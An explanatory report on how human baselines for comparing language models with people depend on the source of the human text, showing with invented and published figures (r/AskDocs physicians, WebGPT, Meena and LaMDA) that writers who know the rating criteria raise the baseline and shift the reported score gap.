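# Human reference responses written to the rating criteria, and their effect on human-versus-model comparisons

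## What human reference responses are and how knowing the rubric changes them

A human reference response is a reply written by a person that researchers use as the standard for judging a language model's reply. (A language model is a program, such as the one behind a chatbot, that produces text after training on a very large amount of it.) Researchers collect these responses to compare models with people, for example to find out whether a chatbot holds a conversation as well as a person does. Usually, a person and a model each reply to the same opening, and raters score both replies on the same criteria. The average score of the human replies is the human baseline, and researchers describe a model that matches it as having reached human level.

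Studies need a human baseline because a model's score means little by itself. A score of 70 out of 100 could be poor or excellent, depending on how people score. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) state in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that finding out how close a system is to human level on a set of tasks requires measuring people on those tasks, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools.

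Setting a human baseline for an arithmetic test is mostly a matter of care, because there is an answer key and everyone taking the test knows the aim is a correct answer. Conversation has no answer key, and people chatting with each other aren't trying to earn a score. The baseline therefore has to come from what particular people wrote, either for their own reasons or on a researcher's instructions. If those instructions include the rating criteria, the writers can aim at them and score higher than people talking normally, so "human level" partly measures skill at meeting the criteria.

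### Three kinds of human text

A found response is a reply that existed before anyone planned the study. It is typically the next turn in a recorded conversation. Researchers cut the conversation off at some point, have the model continue it, and compare its reply with what the person wrote next. Papers often call the person's reply the ground truth, which is a little misleading because it suggests there is one right answer. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that many replies are possible at any point in a dialogue, while a dataset typically holds just one.

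A plain-prompted response is a reply that someone is asked to write for a study without being told how raters will score it. The request itself still influences the reply. For *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), researchers asked paid online workers to write a reasonable continuation of a Twitter dialogue, and told them to make their replies longer to avoid one-word answers. This instruction didn't reveal the scoring criteria, but it made the replies less like real Twitter conversations, in which people do give one-word answers.

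A rubric is the set of criteria that raters apply, such as "sensible" or "specific". A rubric-informed response is a reply that someone writes for a study after the researchers have explained those criteria. The researchers might only name the qualities they want, or they might give writers the raters' own form, with its definitions and worked examples. A writer who has seen the examples can copy their pattern.

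Some instructions are hard to classify as either plain-prompted or rubric-informed. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), researchers recruited writers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and gave them personal stories, including Reddit posts, to answer as a close friend of the narrator would. The instructions suggested first identifying what the narrator was feeling, asked for the best empathetic response the writers could give, and set no length. If raters then score these replies for empathy, the writers knew the name of the criterion and one plausible way to meet it, but had not seen the scoring form. The classification depends on how closely the writers' instructions match the raters' form, so classifying a study's human text requires reading both.

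### Raters, rubrics and what they score

The writer produces a response and the rater scores it. These roles are separate, even when a study hires both from the same pool of workers. This section is about the writer's knowledge of the criteria, since raters have to know them.

A rater can be a person or another model. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use external tools during a conversation, is a current example with model raters. They score each dialogue on five aspects, and each aspect gets one of five values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The total is a weighted sum:

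total = 0.30 × correctness + 0.20 × (consistency + relevance + efficiency) + 0.10 × adaptability

Efficiency here means using few turns and tool calls. Raising it by one step adds 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the total. One step of correctness adds 0.075, and one step of adaptability (how well the assistant handles corrections and unclear requests) adds only 0.025. The dialogues in *ToolTurns* come from models, but a person writing the assistant's part with this formula would know that a wasted turn lowers the score and that patience with a muddled request raises it only a little. Someone simply trying to be helpful would have no reason to weigh the two that way.

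The total in that example is a dialogue-level rating because it scores a whole conversation. A turn-level rating scores one reply, given the conversation before it. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer exchanges with language models, makes the same distinction between fine-grained scores for turns and overall criteria for conversations. The two ratings can differ, since a reply may be good at that point in the conversation but repeat a remark the speaker has already made three times. Smith and colleagues cite repetition and contradiction as faults that only appear over many turns, and hold that the quality of a conversation depends on more than the quality of its individual turns.

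In a static evaluation, people and models reply to conversation openings prepared in advance. In an interactive evaluation, they reply during a live conversation, so each reply affects what comes next. Raters can give turn-level scores in either setting.

### The tennis example

An example from the rater instructions for two Google chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, shows how knowing a rubric changes what people write. It appears in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) and again in *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022). If speaker A says "I love tennis" and speaker B answers "That's nice", raters should mark the reply as not specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. If B answers "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!", they should mark it as specific, because it relates closely to what A was talking about.

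Raters of chatbots had been asking whether a reply made sense, but a program can do fairly well on that question by being vague. Adiwardana and colleagues illustrate this with a toy program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Their raters therefore judge first whether a reply makes sense and, if it does, whether it is specific. Replies that don't make sense count as not specific.

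The criterion exists to catch a fault in machines, but raters who apply it to people also catch something that is hardly a fault. "That's nice" is a normal reply to someone who has just mentioned a hobby such as tennis, and that person wouldn't see it as a failure to converse. It acknowledges the remark and leaves room for them to go on. People also say it when they know little about the hobby or have nothing to add. Adiwardana and colleagues attribute their human speakers' unspecific replies to a momentary lack of ideas, interest or knowledge.

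Two other rules in the LaMDA instructions make the scoring stricter for ordinary talk. Thoppilan and colleagues told raters to choose "not specific" whenever they were in doubt or the reply seemed at all generic. They also told raters to assume that A and B had no history beyond the lines on the screen. A rater who follows this rule cannot consider that "That's nice" might be a dry joke between old friends about the hundredth mention of tennis.

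If a writer given the same opening knows that specific replies earn a point, the obvious move is to mention something particular to tennis, such as a player's name, a tournament, or a question about A's backhand. The writer need not care about tennis or Roger Federer to do this. This isn't dishonest, since the writer is doing what the researchers asked. But the writer chose the reply because of the criterion, and a person chatting over lunch would often not have said it.

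Suppose that each reply earns one point for making sense and one for being specific, and that the overall score is the average of the two percentages. "That's nice" gets 1 and 0, so it averages 0.5, while the Federer reply gets both points and averages 1. In an invented batch of 100 plain-prompted replies, 92 make sense and 56 are specific, so the overall score is (92 + 56) / 2 = 74. Now suppose that the writers learn about the specificity criterion and replace 22 replies like "That's nice" with replies like the Federer one, changing nothing else. Specificity rises to 78 and the overall score to (92 + 78) / 2 = 85. The human baseline has risen by 11 points, although the writers are the same and the number of replies that make sense is still 92.

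### The score gap and its sign

The score gap is the model's score minus the human baseline on the same rubric:

score gap = model score − human baseline

The gap is the model's score minus the human baseline, so it is positive when the model scored higher than the people and negative when it scored lower. Any change in the human score therefore moves the gap in the opposite direction, even if the model's score stays the same.

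The table continues the invented example. The model's replies are the same throughout and score 70. Only the human text changes.

| Human text | Model score | Human baseline | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 70 | 64 | +6 |
| Plain-prompted | 70 | 74 | −4 |
| Rubric-informed | 70 | 85 | −15 |

Someone could truthfully report from these figures that the model beats people by 6 points, falls slightly short of them, or is far behind. A reader told only that the model came "15 points below human level" will probably picture ordinary conversation, where the gap was 4 points.

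The lower part of the table follows from the definitions. Write k for the rubric-knowledge effect, which is the change in the human score when writers learn the criteria and their effort, time and tools stay the same. The rubric-informed baseline is then the plain-prompted baseline plus k, and so

gap against rubric-informed text = gap against plain-prompted text − k

Here k is 11, and −4 − 11 = −15. When k is positive, the model trails people who know the rubric by more than it trails people who are just talking. I expect k to be positive in most cases, but the definition doesn't guarantee it. Writers who try too hard to be specific could become stilted or drift off the subject, lose points for sense, and score lower overall than before.

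Found text usually moves the gap the other way. The original reply was written for someone who shared the writer's history, but raters see only a few lines of that history. A reply that answered a message from last week, or changed the subject for a good reason, can look senseless to them. In the invented figures, 80 of the 100 found replies make sense to raters and 48 are specific, which average to the baseline of 64. A model that scores below plain-prompted writers still beats that baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk from AI, similarly warns that testing people under poor conditions may make the human baseline artificially low and lead readers to overstate the risk from the model. In a study of conversation, the likely mistake is to conclude that the chatbot is better than humans.

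Knowledge of the rubric explains only 11 of the 21 points between 64 and 85. Those 11 points are the difference between plain-prompted and rubric-informed text, and they fit the definition of k only because the example holds everything else fixed. The other 10 points are the difference between found and commissioned text, which has several causes, including the missing history, different writers and different amounts of effort.

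### A better reply or a closer fit

Suppose a study has measured k properly and found it to be 11 points. This could still mean two different things. Knowing that raters wanted specific answers, the writers may have paid more attention to what A had said and written better replies, so that A would have enjoyed the conversation more. Or they may have written replies that only fit the rubric more closely, for example by adding a famous name where A would have been just as happy with "That's nice".

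The same problem exists for written work. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) examine a rubric with 16 criteria, including content, organization and spelling, and point out that the total score can hide which criteria drive a comparison between students and models. A writer who knows that spelling earns points can gain them by proofreading, without having any more to say. Burnell and colleagues discuss the general problem as one of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. If specificity is used as a proxy for being good company, a rise in specificity indicates better company only to the extent that the two are correlated, and that correlation may well weaken once people aim for the score.

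There is a reasonable case for the more favourable reading. *STREAM (ChemBio)* bases its advice on the idea that people, like models, can perform below their ability when nobody tries hard enough to draw it out. On that view, a writer who answers "That's nice" has not been trying, and the criteria only tell the writer what trying would look like. This is persuasive where the rubric describes the task itself, as "give the correct answer" does in arithmetic. It is weaker for the tennis conversation, where the person who says "That's nice" may already be doing all that is called for.

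The rubric score cannot be used to tell which reading is right, because both produce the same number. That requires a judgement from outside the rubric. Smith and colleagues, for example, asked people in live chats to choose which of two replies they would prefer from a partner in a long conversation. Each reading may be right for some of the replies. Of the 22 that changed in the invented batch, A might prefer the new version in 12 cases and the old one in 10. The baseline would still rise by 11 points, as it would if A preferred the old version every time.

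## Choosing where the human responses come from

A researcher who needs a human baseline first has to choose between using existing replies and paying people to write new ones. Existing replies cost almost nothing, there are millions of them, and people wrote them for their own reasons, without a researcher's instructions. New replies cost money and take time, and their writers will respond to whatever the instructions mention.

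Found replies often get low scores for reasons other than quality. Raters lack the history that the participants shared, and they are not the writer's intended audience. Many found replies are short because people who answer strangers for free seldom write at length. The writers also did not know they would be graded, so they made no effort to show qualities that a rubric might reward.

### Replies that raters could not follow

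An early case is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers trained on 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit. In *DIALOGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) paired the chatbot's reply to each of 2,000 randomly chosen Reddit openings with a reply that a Reddit user had posted. Three crowdworkers judged which reply in each pair was more relevant, which was more informative, and which was more likely to have been written by a person, with ties allowed.

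The researchers compared two versions of the chatbot with people. The plain version produced a single reply. The reranked version produced 16 candidates and kept the one from which a second model could best guess the opening. This makes bland replies less likely to be chosen, because a reply like "I don't know" could follow almost anything and gives little clue to the opening.

| Criterion | Chatbot version | Chose chatbot | Tie | Chose human reply |
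|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Plain | 45% | 9% | 47% |
| Informative | Plain | 45% | 4% | 51% |
| Human-like | Plain | 45% | 4% | 50% |
| Relevant | Reranked | 48% | 9% | 43% |
| Informative | Reranked | 50% | 4% | 46% |
| Human-like | Reranked | 50% | 4% | 46% |

The human replies beat the plain version on every criterion, though only narrowly on relevance, and lost to the reranked version on every criterion by a few points. (The appendix to the paper describes the plain version and the human replies as statistically indistinguishable, but the p-values printed there support this only for relevance, where p = 0.055. On the other two criteria the human lead was significant.)

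The last row of the table is the most informative because "which did a person write?" has a correct answer. Raters picked the chatbot's reply 2,978 times and the person's reply 2,781 times, so they were wrong slightly more often than right. The human replies must have lost those votes for some reason other than who wrote them.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues had not expected this result. They attributed it to the many human replies that were erratic or idiosyncratic, or that depended on internet memes the raters didn't know. One rater objected that "I was today years old when I realized this" did not sound human, though it is a stock joke that another Reddit user would have recognised. The researchers also link the result to how such models learn. A model trained to give the most likely reply produces something near the middle of what people might say, while each real reply comes from one person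 and is sometimes odd.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offer it only as a probable cause and did not test it. One test would be to repeat the comparison with regular Reddit users as raters. The result also applies only to single replies. In live chats, Adiwardana and colleagues later found that DialoGPT scored well below people.

One remedy is to remove found replies that depend on something the raters can't see. This is reasonable if someone sets the rule in advance and applies it without knowing the scores. Otherwise the person sorting the replies can easily throw out weak ones along with the context-dependent ones, which raises the human baseline.

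### Doctors on a public forum

Missing context matters less when each exchange is a single question and answer, but a found answer can still get poor ratings because its writer was doing a different job from the one the raters have in mind. The best-known example is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2023). The researchers randomly drew 195 exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer the public's questions. Each exchange dated from October 2022 and included a physician's reply. In December they put the same questions to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5.

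Three health professionals compared each pair of answers without knowing which was which. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. On a five-point scale, the chatbot's answers averaged 4.13 for quality of information and 3.65 for empathy, while the physicians' averaged 3.26 and 2.15. The raters found 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

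The physicians' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician replied that they would probably be fine, told them to flush the eye after any such accident, and gave the number for Poison Control in case they wanted to call. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear what had happened, explained how to rinse the eye and for how long, and described the symptoms that would call for a doctor. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply, giving it an average of 4.67 for empathy, against 2.33 for the physician's. The physician's reply was still a good one for a forum post written between other tasks.

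Several critics made this point when the study came out. James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses* (2023) that the doctors in the published examples had not tried to be empathetic. They knew they were answering in public, whereas ChatGPT is built for private conversation, and on empathy Davenport called the study "far from being a level comparison". Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023), in *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the same journal, argued that the physicians wrote in the style of a social network, and suggested that telling the chatbot to answer like a Reddit user would have made the results more comparable. Researchers could instead ask physicians to answer as they would in a private message to a patient. The Reddit instruction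 would test whether a chatbot makes a better forum volunteer, while the private-message instruction would test whether it writes better to patients.

To see how much of the result was due to length, Ayers and colleagues repeated the analysis on the longer physician answers. Raters still preferred the chatbot, but by a much smaller margin. They chose it 71.4% of the time when the physician's answer was longer than the median, and 62.0% of the time when it was in the longest quarter. Even in that quarter the chatbot's answers were usually much longer, because the quarter begins at about 62 words and three quarters of the chatbot's answers ran to 168 words or more. The analysis also doesn't isolate length, since a doctor who writes more may also have thought more about the answer, or have been replying to a question that had more to discuss.

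Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, used a simpler method to control for length. They took ten exchanges from electronic health records and asked ChatGPT to answer each patient in about as many words as the human had used. This leaves the existing human responses unchanged and adjusts the model's, which are usually easier to adjust.

Later studies have changed the raters, the rubric and the models but still used forum replies as the human text. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025) had members of the public rate the replies, and they also rated the chatbot's higher for quality and empathy. This removes one worry about the original study, whose raters were its coauthors. An analysis of the replies' content found that the chatbot's had more validation, praise for seeking help and encouragement to follow up, and seemed less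 hurried. Physicians can do all of these things, but those volunteering on Reddit have little reason to.

In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), assessors rated replies on ten criteria, including whether a reply recognises uncertainty and whether it gives references. On nine of the ten, at least 45% of the ratings for physicians' Reddit replies were negative. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received more than 90% positive ratings on nine. Gemini may well be better than the 2022 model, but the Reddit volunteers had no more reason than before to write their replies to the rating criteria.

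Readers who rely on summaries of this research can easily miss the problem. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a systematic review, covers eight studies of empathy and concludes that models' replies were generally at least as empathetic as physicians'. It credits Ayers and colleagues with a rigorous design because they used several blinded clinicians and a large sample. These strengths reduce noise and favouritism among the raters, but they don't affect what the physicians were trying to do when they wrote.

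### How much of the deficit is presentation

If existing human replies lose mainly because of how they look, editing them without changing the advice should close much of the gap. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *When AI Gives Advice*. They began with 50 requests for advice from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum about self-discipline, and compared the top-voted human comment on each with answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Raters whose work involves giving advice, such as teachers and coaches, preferred both models' answers to the Reddit comments.

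In a second study, the researchers had a language model revise the top Reddit comments for 25 of the posts, with instructions to keep each writer's message and voice. They did the same to GPT-4o's answers. Raters ranked the revised human comments first for overall effectiveness, ahead of the revised GPT-4o answers. The two swapped places when raters had to think about benefit over several months.

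So a found comment can go from losing to winning without a new human author. But the model filled gaps in the advice as well as tidying the prose, and the average comment grew from 113 words to 317. Another set of revisions, which followed experts' suggestions and stayed close to the original length at 120 words, came last in both rankings. Raters were probably rewarding fullness, though the study can't separate extra length from extra substance. A forum commenter asked for a thorough answer might have supplied both the length and the substance.

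### Two sets of summaries

News summarization shows more directly what happens when a researcher replaces found text with commissioned text. For years, researchers tested summarization programs on two collections of articles. In one, the human summaries are the bullet-point highlights that accompanied stories on the CNN and Daily Mail websites. In the other, XSUM, they are the bold opening sentences of BBC stories. Editors wrote both to run with articles online, and the researchers who built the collections relabelled them as summaries.

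Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had crowdworkers rate these summaries alongside those of ten language models. The raters judged whether each summary was faithful to the article (yes or no) and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. Most of the models outscored the human summaries. On XSUM, the human summaries averaged only 0.37 for faithfulness, where 1 would mean that every rater found every summary faithful. This is probably partly because the standard version of XSUM removes the bold sentence from the article, so a fact that appeared only in that sentence looks invented. The Reddit jokes also suffered from missing context, but here the people who prepared the data removed it.

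The researchers then commissioned new summaries from six freelance writers. The table compares both kinds of human text with the strongest model, Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The last two columns give the score gap.

| Criterion | Instruct Davinci | Dataset summaries | Freelance summaries | Gap, dataset | Gap, freelance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
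| Faithfulness (0 to 1) | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.93 | +0.34 | +0.05 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 3.59 | 4.39 | +0.67 | −0.13 |
| Relevance (1 to 5) | 4.40 | 3.45 | 4.26 | +0.95 | +0.14 |

The model looks far better than people on all three criteria when the human responses are the dataset summaries. It is about level with the freelancers, and slightly behind them on coherence. The model's scores are the same in both comparisons.

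These averages come from separate rounds of rating, so small differences between them mean little. So the researchers also had raters directly compare 100 pairs of summaries, matched for length at 53 words for the freelancers and 52 for the model. The raters split evenly overall but hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.07. Some raters preferred the model's style and others the freelancers', and these preferences cancelled out. One rater had also written summaries for the project, in a style unlike the model's, and still preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time.

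The change in verdict probably reflects how the writers were selected as well as the commissioning itself. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues gave applicants five articles to summarize and hired those whose summaries were best for faithfulness, coherence and relevance, the raters' three criteria. They then asked the freelancers to write about 50 words, as if for a newsletter, and paid $4 for a summary that took 12 to 15 minutes. Selecting writers who already do well on the rubric can raise the baseline even if the writers don't know the rubric. Other researchers who call such text plain-prompted should also say how they chose the writers.

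Good human summaries are expensive, so some researchers have done without them. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) used larger language models to write the reference summaries, since a model can produce hundreds in a few hours. This may be a sensible way to rank small models by how closely their summaries resemble a good one, but it leaves no human baseline, so it can't support any claim about human-level performance.

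### One model against two human references

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared a single model with both found and commissioned text, which allows a rough numerical estimate of the gap between the two. They trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and write paragraph-length answers with references. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The best version of the model wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a second model, trained to predict human preferences, scored highest.

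One WebGPT comparison used answers from demonstrators, the paid contractors who had shown the model how to do the task. They used the same browser as the model, spent about 15 minutes on each answer, and usually had at least an undergraduate degree. The instructions for both demonstrators and raters stressed relevance, coherence and trustworthy sources, so the demonstrators' answers are rubric-informed by this report's definition, as were the human replies for LaMDA. Raters preferred WebGPT's answer to the demonstrator's 56% of the time.

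The other comparison used found text, the highest-voted answer from Reddit, and raters preferred WebGPT's answer 69% of the time. In both comparisons, the researchers counted a tie as half a win for each side.

One model therefore beat people by a modest margin or a large one, depending on which people. To work out what this implies about the two groups of people, one needs a way to chain comparisons together. Subtracting one percentage from the other won't do, since a step from 50% to 60% is not equivalent to a step from 89% to 99%. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It gives every competitor a single strength, and assumes that the difference in strength between two competitors determines how often each one wins. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

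probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

When the strengths are equal, this comes to 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. Rearranging it gives

a − b = ln(probability that A wins / probability that B wins)

The right-hand side is called the log-odds. Unlike percentages, log-odds can be added across comparisons, so A's lead over C is A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Nakano and colleagues used the same relation to train the model that picked the best of the 64 answers.

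Applied to the two results, the calculation runs as follows:

WebGPT's lead over demonstrators = ln(0.56 / 0.44) = 0.24

WebGPT's lead over Reddit answers = ln(0.69 / 0.31) = 0.80

demonstrators' lead over Reddit answers = 0.80 − 0.24 = 0.56

probability that a demonstrator beats a Reddit answer = 1 / (1 + e^−0.56) = 0.64

The model predicts that raters comparing the two kinds of human answer directly would have preferred the demonstrator's about 64% of the time. On this estimate, the gap between the two sets of human answers was larger than WebGPT's lead over the demonstrators.

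The 64% is only illustrative, because the calculation assumes that only the human text changed between the two comparisons, when much else changed too. For the Reddit comparison, Nakano and colleagues hired new raters who had never seen the detailed instructions, and gave them a short version that asked about accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. They also removed the references from WebGPT's answers, because Reddit answers seldom have any and the references would have shown which answers were the model's. WebGPT's text was therefore slightly different in the two comparisons, so the calculation is wrong to treat its strength as the same in both.

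Small changes in the inputs also make a large difference to the implied figure. If the original raters, with their full instructions and the references left in, had preferred WebGPT to the Reddit answers 75% of the time, the implied preference for demonstrators over Reddit would rise from 64% to 70%. If they had preferred WebGPT 62% of the time, it would fall to 56%. Nobody knows whether the changes raised or lowered WebGPT's result. Leaving the references in might have helped WebGPT with raters who cared about sources, or hurt it with raters who wanted a plain explanation.

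Even a perfectly measured 64% would not isolate the effect of knowing the rubric. The demonstrators knew the criteria, but they were also paid, had passed a paid trial period that screened out weaker candidates, and used a browser that collected their references for them. The Reddit writers may have had none of these advantages.

Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful, for reasons that apply well beyond WebGPT. The demonstrators and the model wrote in similar styles, so raters were less likely to identify the model's answers. Both cited sources, which made facts easier to check. Many ELI5 questions receive only a few low-effort answers, so the top-voted one may have had little competition. People also go to ELI5 for original, simple explanations, qualities the researchers did not want to score. The researchers did see one point in favour of the Reddit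 comparison. Their detailed criteria might not match what real users care about, which is why they gave the second group of raters such short instructions.

### Found text that holds up

Found text does not always rate lower than newly written text. In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) collected new replies for DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, and had crowdworkers rate old and new replies to the same 100 openings. The workers rated 95% of the original replies and 92% of the new ones as appropriate or very appropriate. DailyDialog comes from websites for people learning English, so its conversations have to make sense to a stranger without further context. The new writers also had a harder task, because each had to write four different replies to the same opening.

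*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT's answers with existing answers from the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School, which advises other clinicians about medicines. The study used 70 consecutive queries from 2023. All three raters preferred the centre's answers and found fewer factual errors in them. The least experienced rater gave the centre's answers a median of 5 out of 5 for quality of information, and ChatGPT's a median of 2.

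The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do. It is more useful as a contrast with the Reddit physicians. Physicians and pharmacists at the centre draft each answer, and a senior physician has to approve it before it goes out. The rubric defined quality as being well supported, complete, relevant to the clinical decision and suited to the patient. Nobody wrote these answers for the study, but the writers were already working towards much the same criteria as part of their job.

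The same forum can supply different human baselines. *ALFA* (2025), a study of models that ask patients follow-up questions, used replies from r/AskDocs, the forum that Ayers and colleagues sampled. With a language model as the rater, questions from users with verified medical credentials beat the models' questions 50.5% of the time, and questions from other users did so 35.9% of the time. The two groups were responding to different patients, so the 15-point difference does not reflect skill alone. The label "Reddit users" would fit both groups. Kumar and colleagues also tested the comment at the 90th percentile of votes in each discussion, and raters scored it below the top comment on every quality they were asked about. A description of a Reddit baseline therefore has to include who was eligible and how the researcher chose among their replies.

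### Matching the source to the question

The right source depends on what the researcher wants to be able to claim at the end.

| Intended claim | Human text to use |
|---|---|
| The model's replies are better than what people receive in this setting now | Found replies from that setting |
| The model replies as well as people do when someone asks them to | Plain-prompted replies to the same openings |
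| The model meets these criteria as well as people who are trying to meet them | Rubric-informed replies |

Found text is the correct choice for the first claim, even though the answers are short. Someone who posts a question on r/AskDocs will get about 50 words from a busy volunteer, and a comparison with found text can show whether a chatbot would serve that person better. The result does not show that chatbots are more empathetic than doctors in other settings. Ayers and colleagues name the use of forum exchanges as their main limitation. A hospital considering a chatbot to answer patients' messages should compare the chatbot's replies with those its own staff send. The raters should be people like the original readers, or at least see the information those readers had.

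Commissioned text suits claims about ability. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), headache specialists judged summaries of medical research written by experts and by three models. The experts' summaries scored slightly higher overall, though not on every part of the rubric, and received 52% of the specialists' first choices, compared with the 25% expected from an even split among four summaries. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages* (2025), the researchers simulated messages from cancer patients instead of taking posts from a forum, and a medical panel judged the chatbot comparable to physicians in accuracy and safety. Both studies found a smaller gap between humans and models than the r/AskDocs study did. The tasks and models differ too much to attribute this to the source of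 the human text, but the difference is in the expected direction.

A study would settle the matter if it had the same raters judge found, commissioned and current-model replies to the same openings. Gupta and colleagues (2019) and Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) came close to this. The more recent studies each used one source of human replies. Kumar and colleagues, Krichevsky and colleagues and the OMNI study used found replies, and the headache study used commissioned ones.

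Using both need not be expensive. Suppose a study has 100 openings, each with a found reply and a model reply, and three raters score every reply, for a total of 600 ratings. Commissioning one plain-prompted reply per opening brings the total to 900. At $4 per reply, the rate the freelance summarizers received, the writing would cost $400. The raters should see all three replies in random order and under the same instructions, which avoids the problem that made the WebGPT calculation unreliable. Writers and model should also have the same target length, ideally close to that of the found replies. The study can then report the score gap between the model and each kind of human reply. If the two gaps are close, the choice of human text made little difference in that setting. If the model beats the found replies but loses to the commissioned ones, it may improve on what people currently get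 there without being better than what people can write.

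## Deciding whether writers should know the criteria

Google researchers made opposite choices about whether to tell writers the rating criteria in two studies that used the same 1,477 conversation openings. In the 2020 study of the chatbot Meena, Adiwardana and colleagues simply asked crowdworkers to respond to the openings. In the 2022 study of LaMDA, Thoppilan and colleagues told crowdworkers which qualities their replies should have. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how telling writers the criteria affects a human baseline, although the studies differed in other ways too.

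### Two human baselines for the same openings

The openings, known as the Mini-Turing Benchmark, are one to three turns long. Adiwardana and colleagues first took 315 single lines, such as "How are you?", from earlier research and from the Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike chatbots. They then built longer openings from these. In one, speaker A asks whether B likes movies, B mentions sci-fi, and A asks for a favourite. Most of the openings are small talk like this, so people can answer without expertise or preparation.

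Adiwardana and colleagues mention no criteria when they describe what they asked the Meena writers to do, so these replies count as plain-prompted. Raters judged 94% of the replies sensible and 69% specific, for an average of 82%. Volunteers who chatted live with each other scored a few points higher. The researchers attribute the replies that didn't make sense to misunderstandings, missed attempts at humour and a lack of shared background.

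Thoppilan and colleagues collected rubric-informed replies by telling their writers to be safe, sensible, specific, interesting, grounded and informative. They also told the writers to use any outside tools they needed, such as a search system. A reply is grounded if authoritative sources support what it claims about the world, and informative if it contains such supported claims.

Thoppilan and colleagues plotted the human scores on charts but did not print the numbers. They write that their models almost reached the human level on several measures and exceeded it on interestingness. The best LaMDA model scored 92.3% for sense and 79% for specificity, so the human writers presumably scored at least that high on both.

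| Replies from | Sensible | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena's human writers, who did not have the criteria | 94% | 69% | 82% |
| LaMDA, largest version | 92.3% | 79% | 85.7% |
| LaMDA's human writers, who had the criteria | about 92% or more | 79% or more | about 86% or more |

LaMDA's average score is about 4 points higher than that of the human writers in the Meena study, who were just responding, but no higher than that of the writers in its own study, who knew the criteria. On specificity alone, LaMDA is 10 points ahead of the first group and level with or behind the second. If Thoppilan and colleagues had reused the 2020 baseline, they could have reported that LaMDA was better than people at casual conversation.

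### What else differed

Human specificity rose by at least 10 points from Meena to LaMDA, but giving writers the list of qualities was only one of several changes, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the criteria. LaMDA's writers could also look things up, and they answered a random sample of the openings rather than the full set Meena's writers had. The studies were two years apart and used different workers, possibly at different pay. LaMDA's raters also answered an extra question about whether each reply was interesting.

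Chance is an unlikely explanation. With 1,477 replies, a score of 69% has a standard error (the typical size of the error that comes from sampling) of

√(0.69 × 0.31 / 1,477) = 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. Even if LaMDA's writers had answered only 100 openings, which would give their score a standard error of about 4 points, a difference of 10 points would be more than twice the combined error.

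A change in the raters' standards is harder to rule out. Both papers give scores on these openings for models that had not yet learned from any ratings, and both teams picked replies in nearly the same way, by sampling several candidates and keeping a highly probable one. Meena, with 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), averaged 74%. The smallest version of LaMDA, with 2 billion, averaged 62%, and the largest, with 137 billion, only 65%. Stricter raters would explain LaMDA's lower scores. If so, human scores rose despite harsher marking, and 10 points understates the change. But the training text could also explain them. Meena learned entirely from social media conversations, while half of LaMDA's text was other material, such as web pages, code and Wikipedia.

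Researchers can settle this by having the new raters score a batch of the old human replies. They can also avoid the problem by collecting their own human replies and having the same raters score them alongside the model's.

### How the criteria change what people write

The most direct effect of knowing the criteria is that writers add something to satisfy each one. Thoppilan and colleagues give the example of a user who loves Eurovision, the song contest. The reply "Me too" scores 0 for specificity, but "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" scores 1. The four added words repeat the topic and give the user almost no new information, but a writer who knows the criterion can add something like them every time.

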